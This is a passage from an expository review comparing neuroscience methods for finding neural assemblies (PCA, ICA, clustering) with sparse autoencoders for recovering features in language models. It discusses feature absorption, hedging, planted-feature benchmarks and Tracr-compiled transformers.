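The three vectors add up to zero, so the average activity is zero. The variance is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5 along the vertical axis and (0 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 = 0.5 along the horizontal axis. The two coordinates are uncorrelated because features 2 and 3 contribute equal and opposite amounts to the covariance. The variance is therefore 0.5 in every direction, and PCA cannot rank one direction above another. Both eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 1, so neither exceeds the Marčenko-Pastur bound, and a neuroscientist following the standard procedure would conclude that there are no assemblies.

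One could skip that test and run ICA for two directions anyway. Excess kurtosis, the measure of non-Gaussianity from the previous section, is −1.5 in every direction, so it doesn't single out any direction either. If the features are rarer, with each present 1% of the time and nothing present otherwise, excess kurtosis rises to 47 but is still the same in every direction. Skewness (how lopsided a distribution is) does vary, and is greatest along the three features. An algorithm that used it could find feature 1. Its second direction would then have to be at right angles to the first, along the horizontal axis, where feature 2 has the value 0.87 and feature 3 has the value −0.87. The sign would still distinguish these two features, but neither would have a direction of its own.

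An SAE with three latents can represent all three features if each latent uses one of the three vectors as both its encoder row and its decoder direction, with no biases. When feature 1 is present, the encoder computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0. The decoder then returns *u*₁ exactly.

The L1 penalty also favours this solution. A weighted sum of unit vectors cannot be longer than the sum of its weights, so the SAE needs a total activation of at least 1 to reconstruct a vector of length 1 exactly. The total is exactly 1 only if a latent points in the same direction as the vector, so the SAE needs a latent along each feature to reach this minimum for all three inputs.

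### When sparse features can be recovered

The example favored the SAE because only one feature was present at a time. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the encoder computes 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The SAE identifies the right two features, but at half their strength.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) uses the same three directions to show that features can vanish altogether. When the true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE outputs 0.3, 0 and 0. The three vectors add up to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same activation as the true strengths, and no method can determine which set is correct from the activation. A classical algorithm that finds the exact sum with the smallest total strength would return 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The SAE also loses the second feature because its encoder is too simple. To get 0.4, the first latent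 would have to add the vertical coordinate to 0.58 times the absolute value of the horizontal one, which a single ReLU can't do.

Cui and colleagues then asked when an SAE recovers the true features completely. They assumed that the features are independent and that each is absent with probability *S*. Their SAE has no biases, uses the same weights to encode and decode, and minimizes only the reconstruction error. They proved that as *S* approaches 1, the true directions become an optimal solution, and that this solution is unique, apart from the order of the latents, if there are as many latents as features. Intuitively, when features are extremely rare, almost every input that contains any feature contains only one, as in the three-feature example.

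This guarantee requires that no two feature directions have a positive dot product, and at most 2*d* directions in *d* dimensions can satisfy this. Even the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues does not meet this condition, because its neighbouring features have a dot product of 0.31. Cui and colleagues' own simulations do not meet it either, because they used 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40.

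Leaving out the sparsity penalty also matters. An SAE with four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, reconstructs every point in the plane perfectly. It reconstructs better than the three true directions whenever two features are present together, even though none of its latents represents feature 2 or feature 3 on its own. Cui and colleagues state that if the features form pairs or polygons, the true directions remain optimal at lower sparsity for any SAE with at least as many latents as features. The four-latent SAE is a counterexample. It also shows that uniqueness can fail when there are exactly 2*d* features. If the true features are two opposite pairs at right angles, rotating all four latents by the same angle leaves the reconstruction perfect. An L1 penalty would rule out the rotated versions, because they need two active latents where one would be enough.

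Their conclusion that realistic features cannot be fully separated is therefore stronger than their proofs support, though it may well be true. Real activations contain many features at once. One SAE discussed below has about 16,000 latents, of which 59 are active on a typical token. But working in two dimensions exaggerates the problem. If 59 features of strength 1 have random directions in a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions, their combined interference with any other feature is typically about √(59/1,280), or 0.21. A threshold could remove most of this interference.

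Assuming random directions is probably too optimistic, since related features may well have similar directions. Barez and colleagues explain that classical dictionary learning can recover the true dictionary when its directions are close enough to orthogonal, but they think strong overlaps are likely unavoidable in language models. They also describe recent work that fine-tunes the language model together with its SAE and forces the SAE's directions to be orthogonal. This makes the features easier to identify, but they are features of the modified model rather than the original.

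Cui and colleagues' own remedy reweights the reconstruction error and leaves the language model unchanged. It gives less weight to dimensions that seem to mix more features, using variance as a stand-in for how cleanly a dimension represents one feature. With the stronger version of this weighting, a score for how well another language model could describe the latents rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points in Pythia-160M, a small language model. This suggests the latents became easier to interpret, but it is weaker evidence that they got closer to the true features, which are unknown in this model.

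### Features that occur together

Cui and colleagues' theorems assume independent features, but features of text are often related. In the extreme case, two features always occur together in the same proportion. They then appear in the activations only as a sum, so no method that uses activations alone can separate them. An SAE will tend to use one latent for the pair because this lowers the total activation. If the two directions are at right angles and both strengths are 1, two latents have a total activation of 2, while one latent pointing between them has an activation of 1.41.

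A more common case is a feature that implies another, as being a pig implies being a mammal. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that SAEs handle such pairs badly, a problem they call feature absorption. Their main example is the word "short", which starts with S. An SAE could represent it by activating both a "starts with S" latent and a "short" latent. But it can use one fewer active latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leaving the general latent off for this word.

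They also proved that absorption lowers the loss. Let *p* be the direction of the general feature (the parent) and *c* that of the specific one (the child), both of length 1 and at right angles. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption:

- The parent latent's encoder row is *p* − δ*c*, and its direction is *p*.
- The child latent's encoder row is *c*, and its direction is *c* + δ*p*.

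When only the parent is present, its latent has activation 1 and the reconstruction is exact. When both are present, the parent latent has activation 1 − δ and the child latent has activation 1, so the reconstruction is (1 − δ)*p* + *c* + δ*p* = *p* + *c*, which is exact for any δ. But the total activation is 2 − δ, so the penalty is smallest with full absorption (δ = 1). If the parent is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, always with the parent, full absorption lowers the average total activation from 0.30 to 0.25.

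In the proof, the child latent's direction can grow longer than 1, which SAEs usually don't allow. If its length is fixed at 1, the child latent's activation has to rise to √(1 + δ²) to compensate. Full absorption then gives an average of 0.27, which is still a reduction, but a smaller one.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training an SAE with four latents on four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with another, its parent, the SAE absorbed the parent completely. Neither superposition nor a shortage of latents can explain this, because the space had far more dimensions than features and the SAE had a latent for each feature.

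Absorption was only partial when the parent's strength varied. With parent and child both at strength 1, the child latent's activation was 1.27 and the parent latent's was 0.22. The formulas give these values for δ = 0.78 and directions of length 1. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, its latent switched off. Absorption was weaker still when the child sometimes occurred without the parent. In a run where this happened 5% of the time, the parent latent's activation was 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1 when the parent was alone.

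The same thing happens in language models. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word was active instead. The researchers had separately used labelled examples to find a "starts with S" direction. The "short" latent's direction overlapped with it only about a fifth as much as the first latent's did, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" part from the latent's direction, ablation no longer had a significant effect.

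The paper reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 2B and a few for two other models. Even TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, showed it. This makes sense because a TopK SAE has a fixed number of active latents per token, and absorption frees one of them for something else. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, so making an SAE larger does not solve the problem.

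Their measurements probably understate the problem, because they counted only cases where the general latents were completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominated. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, extends the measure to partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature.

In the four-feature experiment, absorption left the parent latent's direction correct but made the latent inactive on some inputs where the parent feature was present. A researcher who used the latent to locate the feature would therefore miss some of the tokens where it occurs.

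An SAE with fewer latents than there are true features has the opposite problem. It mixes correlated features together, as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging*. The cause is the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty. If an SAE with no penalty or biases has only one latent for the parent and child above, it reconstructs best when the latent's direction is the parent plus about 0.24 times the child, because including a little of the child reduces the error whenever both are present. PCA would give the same direction if the mean weren't subtracted first, so a narrow SAE can make much the same mistake as PCA does with overlapping assemblies.

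The three researchers consider it almost certain that SAEs for language models have too few latents and that the underlying features are correlated. They suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs perform worse than methods trained on labelled examples. Hedging gets worse as the SAE gets narrower, while absorption gets worse as it gets wider, so no width may avoid both. They propose an improved version of the Matryoshka SAE, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one, and they hope that understanding hedging will lead to further improvements.

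ICA also has trouble with related features. Whitening forces its components to be uncorrelated, but the parent and child in the example have a correlation of 0.40, so ICA cannot return both exactly, even with plenty of dimensions and unlimited data.

### Independence or sparsity?

ICA is meant to find independent signals and SAEs to find sparse ones, but Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* that in practice ICA selects for sparse signals too. They studied ICA applied to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood flow in many small volumes called voxels. In fMRI work, each component is usually a map of the brain, so independence is a property of the maps across voxels rather than of activity over time.

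The first tests used FastICA and InfoMax, the two most popular ICA algorithms for fMRI, on simulated maps of 100 by 100 voxels. Each map had a rectangle of high activity on a background of low activity. Two such maps are independent if the first rectangle covers the same share of the second rectangle as it does of the whole map. Moving a rectangle therefore changes the dependence between the maps without changing either map's distribution of values.

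Both algorithms' success seemed to depend much more on sparsity than on independence. When the rectangles covered 15% and 20% of the map, both algorithms failed in one version of the test even though the maps were independent. They succeeded when the rectangles no longer overlapped, although the maps were then dependent, since a voxel in one rectangle could not be in the other. When the rectangles covered 4% and 5%, the algorithms succeeded at every degree of overlap.

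An experiment with three volunteers supported the same conclusion. The volunteers watched two flashing wedges, each covering a third of a disc. In one condition, the wedges overlapped just enough to be independent within the disc, but the algorithms did not separate the responses noticeably better. In most cases, they did better when the analysis covered the whole brain instead of only the area that responded to the disc, which made the active regions a smaller share of the total.

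Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) disagreed in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*. They recreated the simulated maps and found a simpler explanation for the failures. With medium and large rectangles, the values in each map had two peaks and an excess kurtosis close to zero, the value for a Gaussian. FastICA and InfoMax, with their usual settings, assume a single peak and heavy tails, so they should fail on such maps whether or not the maps are sparse.

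They then added a case with very large rectangles, in which almost everything was active. These maps were the least sparse by the original definition, but they had the highest kurtosis, at about 5.6. Both algorithms separated them even better than the small rectangles. A more flexible ICA algorithm, which doesn't assume heavy tails, succeeded with all four sizes.

Calhoun and colleagues explain convincingly why the algorithms failed, but their very large rectangles are sparse in another sense. Almost every voxel is active, so most values lie near the map's average and the few inactive voxels lie far from it. Calhoun and colleagues themselves note that a signal's sparsity depends on where zero is set, and that researchers usually subtract the mean from fMRI data before using ICA. After that subtraction, sparse and heavy-tailed signals are nearly the same. The two groups therefore disagree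 more about terminology than about what the usual algorithms find.

ICA and SAEs are mathematically linked. Daubechies and colleagues pointed out that FastICA and InfoMax implicitly assume components with a probability density proportional to exp(−α|*u*|^γ). With γ = 1 and Gaussian noise, finding the most probable components means minimizing a squared error plus an L1 penalty. This is the SAE's loss, except that SAEs also require latents to be non-negative.

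The standard formula for FastICA, which Liu and Han use, shows the same link. It measures non-Gaussianity with the average of log cosh(*u*), which is almost |*u*| − 0.69 when |*u*| is large. A heavy-tailed signal has a lower average than a Gaussian one with the same variance. So when the features are heavy-tailed, ICA comes close to minimizing the L1 penalty over rotations of the whitened data.

If the features are independent, rarely active and no more numerous than the dimensions, ICA and an SAE should find much the same directions. When there are more features than dimensions, as in the three-feature example, only the SAE has enough directions. The SAE's latents also can't be negative, so it may need two latents to represent the positive and negative ends of one ICA component.

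ICA has an advantage over SAEs for features that are almost always present. Suppose a feature appears on every token with a strength uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This distribution is non-Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of −1.2, so a flexible ICA algorithm can find the feature. An SAE would have to keep a latent active on nearly every token, which its training discourages. Liu and Han found that the directions of public SAEs are much less Gaussian than random directions, although the SAEs were not trained for this, and that they partly overlap with ICA directions.

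## Tests where the true structure is known

Nobody can check a proposed assembly in a brain, or a proposed feature in a trained language model, against the right answer. Researchers therefore also test their methods on data in which they have planted the structure, and on machines whose workings they already understand. The methods often recover much of the structure in these tests, but the results depend heavily on the method, and a method can fit the data very well while getting the structure wrong.

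### Eight algorithms on simulated recordings

The 2011 simulations by Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues had at most 40 neurons. In 2018, Mölter and colleagues ran a much larger test on simulated calcium imaging, which uses a fluorescent molecule that lights up when a neuron fires. This lets a microscope record hundreds of neurons at once, but the glow fades slowly and blurs the timing of the spikes.

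By default, each simulated recording lasted an hour and contained 469 neurons, with ten assemblies averaging 16 neurons each. Each neuron fired randomly at a background rate of one to six spikes per second. About once every 100 seconds, each assembly became active and all its members fired six times as fast for half a second. Neurons outside the assemblies had similar bursts, but each at its own times. The simulated microscope took two samples per second, and the settings imply that two or more assemblies were active together in about eight of the 7,200 samples.

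Four of the eight algorithms start with PCA. Two then apply ICA and two apply Promax, a rotation that lets the final directions meet at angles other than 90 degrees. In each pair, one algorithm counts assemblies with the Marčenko-Pastur bound and the other with circular shifts. A circular shift slides a neuron's recording by a random amount, which destroys its coordination with other neurons but keeps its slow rises and falls. The algorithm counts how many eigenvalues of the original data exceed nearly all the eigenvalues from 500 rounds of shifting.

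The other four algorithms compare whole patterns of activity. One is a form of frequent item set mining, and the other three, CORE, SVD and similarity graph clustering, look for moments with similar activity. Similarity graph clustering links each moment of high activity to the moments most like it, estimates how many tightly linked groups there are, and averages the activity in each group to get an assembly.

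Mölter and colleagues scored the results with a measure called Best Match. The distance between a true assembly *A* and a found assembly *A*′ is

*d*(*A*, *A*′) = 1 − |*A* ∩ *A*′| / |*A* ∪ *A*′|

The distance between a true assembly and a found one is the fraction of their combined neurons that belong to only one of them. If a found assembly has 12 of the 16 true members and four wrong ones, the distance is 1 − 12/20 = 0.4. The score uses the distance from each true assembly to the nearest found one and from each found assembly to the nearest true one. It equals 1 minus the average of all these distances. An algorithm that finds all ten assemblies exactly but also reports ten others that share no neurons with them scores 0.67. An algorithm that finds exactly five of ten non-overlapping assemblies, with every member correct, and reports nothing else also scores 0.67.

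| Algorithm | Simulated recordings | Assemblies found in zebrafish |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity graph clustering | Right number, good match | 8 |
| ICA, circular shifts | Right number, good match | 5 |
| ICA, Marčenko-Pastur | Right number, good match | 2 |
| Promax, circular shifts | Good match, slightly too few in large arrays | 5 |
| CORE | Right number by default, too many when more were planted | 1 |
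| SVD | Right number by default, poor match | 5 |
| Promax, Marčenko-Pastur | More and more as the array grew | 16 |
| Frequent item set mining | More and more as the array grew | 27 |

The array ranged from 217 to 919 neurons but always had ten assemblies, so the last two algorithms detected assemblies that did not exist. Promax did so because it uses the Marčenko-Pastur bound, which is derived for independent samples. The glow halves every second and is sampled twice per second, so neighbouring samples of the same neuron have a correlation of about 0.71. This roughly triples the variance of chance correlations between neurons. The bound for 469 neurons and 7,200 samples is 1.58, but noise alone can produce eigenvalues of roughly 2.1 here.

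ICA with the same bound avoided the problem because Mölter and colleagues added a further test, which discards any direction whose weights follow a bell curve. In such a direction, no neuron stands out as a member of an assembly.

All the algorithms did worse as the assemblies shared more neurons. At the strongest overlap tested, 0.35, two assemblies shared on average 35% of the members of the smaller one. Mölter and colleagues still describe similarity graph clustering and ICA with circular shifts as quite robust to overlap. The number of assemblies the better algorithms found stabilized only after about half an hour of recording, or 18 activations per assembly, and they found none unless members fired at least about twice as fast as usual.

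The researchers then tested the algorithms on a real recording from the optic tectum, the main visual area of a zebrafish larva's brain. The fish saw spots of light in 11 positions, 20 times each. Mölter and colleagues averaged the responses to each position to get a reference set of assemblies. Three of the responses were weak and overlapping, so they expected an algorithm to find between eight and 11 assemblies. Only similarity graph clustering did, and its assemblies also matched the reference best. The comparison may have favoured it a little, because it averages moments of similar activity, which is similar to how the researchers built the reference. More worryingly, ICA with the Marčenko-Pastur bound found only two assemblies, although it had done nearly as well as the best algorithms in the simulations.

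Mölter and colleagues conclude that earlier findings based on these algorithms may need re-evaluation, but that a low score does not necessarily make a study's broader conclusions wrong.

### What this predicts for transformers

Overlap lowered every algorithm's score, and features in a transformer are likely to overlap far more than these assemblies did. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) give a rough idea of how much in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a small language model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, of which only eight could be active on any token. Most of these neurons seem to represent something specific, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story. They then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these layers, so the same computation had to fit into an eighth as many neurons.

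Each original neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 neurons in the smaller layer, and each of that layer's 1,024 neurons drew mainly on about 150 of the original neurons. One neuron mixed four unrelated patterns, including body parts after "own" and expressions of time after "upon".

If the groups of 20 were random, two of them would share only 0.4 neurons on average, or 2% of their members, which is within the default range of Mölter and colleagues' simulations. Features that often occurred together shared more. But each neuron belongs to many more groups here, roughly 150 features on average. In the default simulation, which has ten assemblies of 16 among 469 neurons, the average is 0.34 assemblies. A test in which pairs of assemblies overlap only slightly can therefore still be far too easy.

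The best algorithms in the simulations would each have a problem with such a layer:

- PCA followed by ICA cannot return 8,192 directions from 1,024 neurons, however it counts them.
- Similarity graph clustering, like the clustering of time bins described earlier, struggles with simultaneous features. Two tokens that share one of their eight active features will usually differ in the other seven.
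- The bell-curve test that rescued ICA would do harm in the residual stream, where a feature with a random direction has weights that follow a bell curve almost exactly. The test would discard it as noise.

Neighbouring tokens are also related, since they belong to the same passage and usually the same topic, so the Marčenko-Pastur bound may again be too low. These methods will probably disagree about a transformer at least as much as they did about the zebrafish, and their ranking in the simulations is probably not much help in deciding which to trust.

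### Planted features for sparse autoencoders

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a similar test for SAEs, but with many more features. It generates artificial activations in 768 dimensions from 16,384 known features. Each activation is the usual weighted sum of feature directions, plus a constant. The directions are random, then adjusted slightly to reduce overlap. On average, a feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour is about 0.15.

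The features are meant to occur realistically. The most common is present in up to 40% of activations and the rarest in about 0.05%, with an average of 34 present at once. Some features are weakly correlated. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which a feature can be present only if its parent is. Two children of the same parent are never present together, and a child tends to be stronger when its parent is. The tree structure should cause the absorption described in the previous section.

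Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they believe that SAEs for real language models are also too narrow. They use three main measures:

- Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs.
- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the directions match as well as possible, then averages the cosine similarities. Random directions would score around 0.15.
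- The F1 score measures whether a latent is active on the right inputs. It combines precision (the share of the latent's activations that are correct) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches).

A fourth measure, uniqueness, checks whether several latents have settled on the same feature.

No SAE type did well on every metric. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, but poor explained variance. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs were nearly tied and ranked in the middle on reconstruction and recovery. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best explained variance but poor MCC and F1. For all types, allowing more latents to be active raised recall and lowered precision.

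For comparison, classifiers trained on labelled examples reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so these features could easily be read from the activations with a single direction each. The SAEs had the much harder task of finding features without labels, but anyone looking for unknown features in a language model would have to do the same.

In a follow-up, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used the same artificial activations to check the tests that researchers use on real language models, where nobody can calculate an MCC. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on these activations, and their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, far above chance but well short of 1. One common test measures how well a classifier can detect a concept using only a few latents. Its results tracked MCC reasonably well, but with 16 latents the accuracy was above 0.99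 for almost every SAE, so the scores barely separated the good SAEs from the mediocre ones.

Another test measures how well ablating a few latents removes a bias from a classifier. Chanin included a perfect SAE, built from the 4,096 most common true features, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents ablated instead of the usual ten, SAEs with better MCC tended to score worse. Without planted features, it would have been very hard to tell that the test was at fault. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises the related worry that SAEs with random features can match trained ones on several common tests.

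### How good reconstruction can hide wrong features

The results for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs show that explained variance and feature recovery can rank SAEs in opposite orders. One reason is that the SAE is too narrow. The perfect SAE in Chanin's test leaves out 12,288 features, and all of their activity counts as error. Hedging reduces this error, so the best reconstruction comes from directions that are slightly wrong.

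A second reason is that a flexible enough encoder can fit almost anything. Suppose an SAE has 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions and chooses 25 of them by matching pursuit. Because it can pick the directions closest to the activation, a rough calculation suggests that it would capture about 30% of the squared length of an arbitrary vector, even though the directions are meaningless. In 256 dimensions, the same procedure would capture more than half, because random directions overlap more in a smaller space.

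Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this pattern when they reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 without changing the number of features. Packing the features more tightly lowered the explained variance of every other type of SAE but raised that of Matching Pursuit SAEs, even as their MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that Matching Pursuit SAEs exploit the accidental overlap between features, and suggest that this may be why the simple encoders of ordinary SAEs have been so hard to outperform.

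The gap between fit and recovery also appears in a model trained on real text. In Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model, the output of an MLP layer is exactly a sum of eight vectors from a known list of 8,192, which is the structure an SAE assumes. They gave an SAE the right number of latents and the right number of active ones, which should have ruled out hedging from a narrow dictionary and errors from a wrong sparsity setting. The SAE reconstructed the output with a normalized error of 3.8%, but the average cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest latent direction was 0.465, compared with roughly 0.24 for random directions.

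A transcoder did much better, with an error of 1% and an average similarity of 0.709. It resembles an SAE but predicts the layer's output from the layer's input, so it has to approximate the computation as well as represent the result. The advantage held for other sparsity settings and for BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to the extra constraint, because many sets of directions can reconstruct the output but fewer can also reproduce how it depends on the input.

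The averages slightly understate performance, since they appear to include neurons that are almost never active, which no method could learn from the data. Some neurons in the sparse model may also be mixtures of features, though probably fewer than in an ordinary model. Given a description of a neuron, another language model could tell whether the neuron was active on a piece of text with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. The SAE's poor score is still hard to dismiss, because the model builds its output from these vectors.

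The transcoder result suggests adapting assembly methods to use both the inputs and outputs of each layer, which researchers know exactly in a transformer but neuroscientists rarely have. PCA, ICA and SAEs use only the activity in one place.

### Transformers compiled from programs

Researchers can also write a transformer with known contents by hand. Tracr, a tool built at Google DeepMind (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), converts short programs into transformer weights. A programmer writes a procedure, such as sorting a list or checking whether brackets match, and Tracr determines which attention and MLP layers will carry it out.

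One example program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold information about the input, one records whether the current token is an x, and one holds the answer. An MLP layer computes whether the current token is an x, and an attention layer averages that value over the positions so far to get the answer.

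Locating features in this model is trivial, because every variable has its own dimensions and the compiler labels them. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover the original program from compiled weights. It reproduced over 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced behaved the same way as the originals. They attribute this success to the simple form of Tracr's weights, and the weights of a trained language model don't have that form.

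To make the problem more realistic, Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream by training a matrix that maps its 14 dimensions to fewer, while keeping the rest of the model fixed. The model needed only six dimensions to do its task about as well as before. With eight, the matrix mostly gave separate dimensions to the variables the program needs and dropped the letters a, b and c, which don't affect the answer. It stored the token positions in overlapping directions, as superposition theory predicts for features that never occur together.

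PCA with eight components gave a different result because it ranks directions by how much they vary, not by whether the model uses them. If the letters a, b, c and x are equally common, the variable "this token is an a" has a variance of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. The answer is an average over several tokens, so by the fifth token its variance is only about 0.04. PCA therefore ranks the irrelevant letter above the answer. The same could easily happen in a language model, where the most variable directions need not be the most important.

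Compressing a model to add superposition also makes the compiler's labels less reliable. After Lindner and colleagues compressed a sorting program, it still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The original used a separate dimension for each position a token could move to, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single number. The labels were no longer exactly right, so only models without superposition have fully reliable labels. Lindner and colleagues call such tests "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

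### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Even a method that finds real structure may not explain how a system works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. They knew the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment and could remove any of them. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated only the start of each.

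*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* first tested the effect of removing single transistors from a simulated chip that ran video games. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all the games, and removing any one of another 1,565 made no difference, but some transistors were essential to only one game. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and which of them a game needs has little to do with what the game is about, so it would be misleading to call one of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

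Jonas and Kording then counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but none of the five they examined was directly involved in setting it. Most pairs among 64 transistors were only weakly correlated, yet the group as a whole was far from independent, much as in real brains.

The analysis closest to assembly detection used non-negative matrix factorization, which describes the activity as a sum of a few patterns with no negative values. Jonas and Kording extracted six patterns and compared their activity over time with 25 known signals inside the chip. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The method had found groups of transistors that were active together for a real reason, but the patterns explained almost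 nothing about how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction.

Jonas and Kording take this as a warning that more data will not be enough to understand the brain. The result is mildly encouraging for the narrower task of locating features, because the patterns did correspond to signals that engineers recognize. But the clock is probably an easy case, since it drives activity across the whole chip, and a method that favours widely shared activity will tend to find such signals first. In a transformer, a signal such as token position might similarly dominate the results and hide the features a researcher cares about.

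### The assumptions behind planted data

People who plant structure in data usually make the same assumptions about it as the people who design the methods. Mölter and colleagues planted groups of neurons that raise their firing rates together, and then tested how well the algorithms found groups of that kind. SynthSAEBench plants features that are directions, are rarely active and add together, which are the same assumptions SAEs are built on. If some features in language models are curves or depend on each other in more complicated ways, no score on the benchmark would reveal it.

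The details of a benchmark can also favour particular methods. The trees in SynthSAEBench have 128 features at the top level, 512 at the second and 2,048 at the third. The Matryoshka SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested had nested dictionaries of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. This match may have helped them, although they also came first when the trees were deeper and had fewer branches. Their good scores on SAEBench, which uses real language models, are further evidence that the advantage isn't just an artefact.

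Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess how many features there are, how strongly they are correlated and how tightly they are packed. They see the benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to work when they may not. This is a good reason to take failures more seriously than successes. But they go too far in concluding that the bottleneck is the SAEs rather than the hypothesis that features are directions. Both could be at fault, because the benchmark shows that SAEs have a problem even if the hypothesis is true but doesn't test whether it is true of language models.

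*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) raises a more general objection to testing methods on systems where the answer is known. Researchers who know what a method should find may unknowingly steer it toward that result, and simple planted examples encourage methods that find only simple mechanisms. Lindsay would rather test neuroscience methods on trained artificial networks that nobody understands yet. These networks work more like brains than a microprocessor does, and researchers can record and alter every unit.

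When the true structure is unknown, researchers have to judge a method by the predictions it leads to. Lindsay proposes four grades: a method may produce nothing interpretable, offer some intuition but no clear next step, suggest a specific experiment, or suggest an experiment whose result confirms the idea. For example, if a version of PCA separates a network's activity into components for the identity of a handwritten digit and components for the noise in the image, removing the noise components should make the network better at recognizing digits.

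This avoids building the answer into the data, but a prediction can succeed even when the direction is inexact. In the sparse model above, SAE directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.465 with the closest true vector. Pushing the activity along a direction with that similarity would move it almost half as far along the true vector as an equally large push in exactly the right direction, which could easily be enough to produce the predicted effect.

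## PCA and ICA applied to language models

Jeffrey Elman used PCA in 1991 to follow the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it read a sentence word by word, according to Barez and colleagues. When researchers began training SAEs on language models, they used PCA and ICA mainly as baselines. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, compared all three methods on Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream.

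Cunningham and colleagues compared the methods by scoring how interpretable each direction was. They gave GPT-4 five short pieces of text on which the direction was strongly active, and it wrote a description, such as "legal terms and court case references". GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the activation on every token of ten other pieces, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect description would score 1. The first five latents of an SAE for layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, so even SAE latents were often hard to describe.

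With 150 directions from each method, the SAE's latents scored far higher in the early layers than ICA, PCA, random directions or the residual coordinates. The lead shrank in later layers, where ICA was about level with the SAE in layer 4 and the SAE was barely better than the alternatives in the final layer. ICA did best among the alternatives. The residual coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions, as one would expect if they are arbitrary.

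In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that SAEs find more interpretable features than other methods. That was a fair reading of their results, but the test put ICA at a disadvantage. They ran ICA on only about 4 million activations because it converged slowly, while they trained the SAEs on 5 to 50 million. Liu and Han add that the ICA baseline used a standard, unoptimized program. ICA components also have a positive and a negative end, which can respond to different things. Cunningham and colleagues describe setting negative activations to zero for random directions and residual coordinates, but do not mention doing so for ICA or PCA. If the ICA and PCA activations kept their signs, a single description had to cover both ends of a component.

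SAEs with half as many latents as dimensions scored about as well as much larger ones, so the SAE's higher scores did not come from having more directions than dimensions. A larger dictionary gave more features without making them clearer. A method like ICA, which can't find more directions than dimensions, might therefore still find some features well.

### How a few huge activations distort PCA

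Massive activations cause a problem for PCA on language models. These are enormous values that some residual coordinates take on a few tokens, often including the first one in a text. Researchers link them to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever the text is about.

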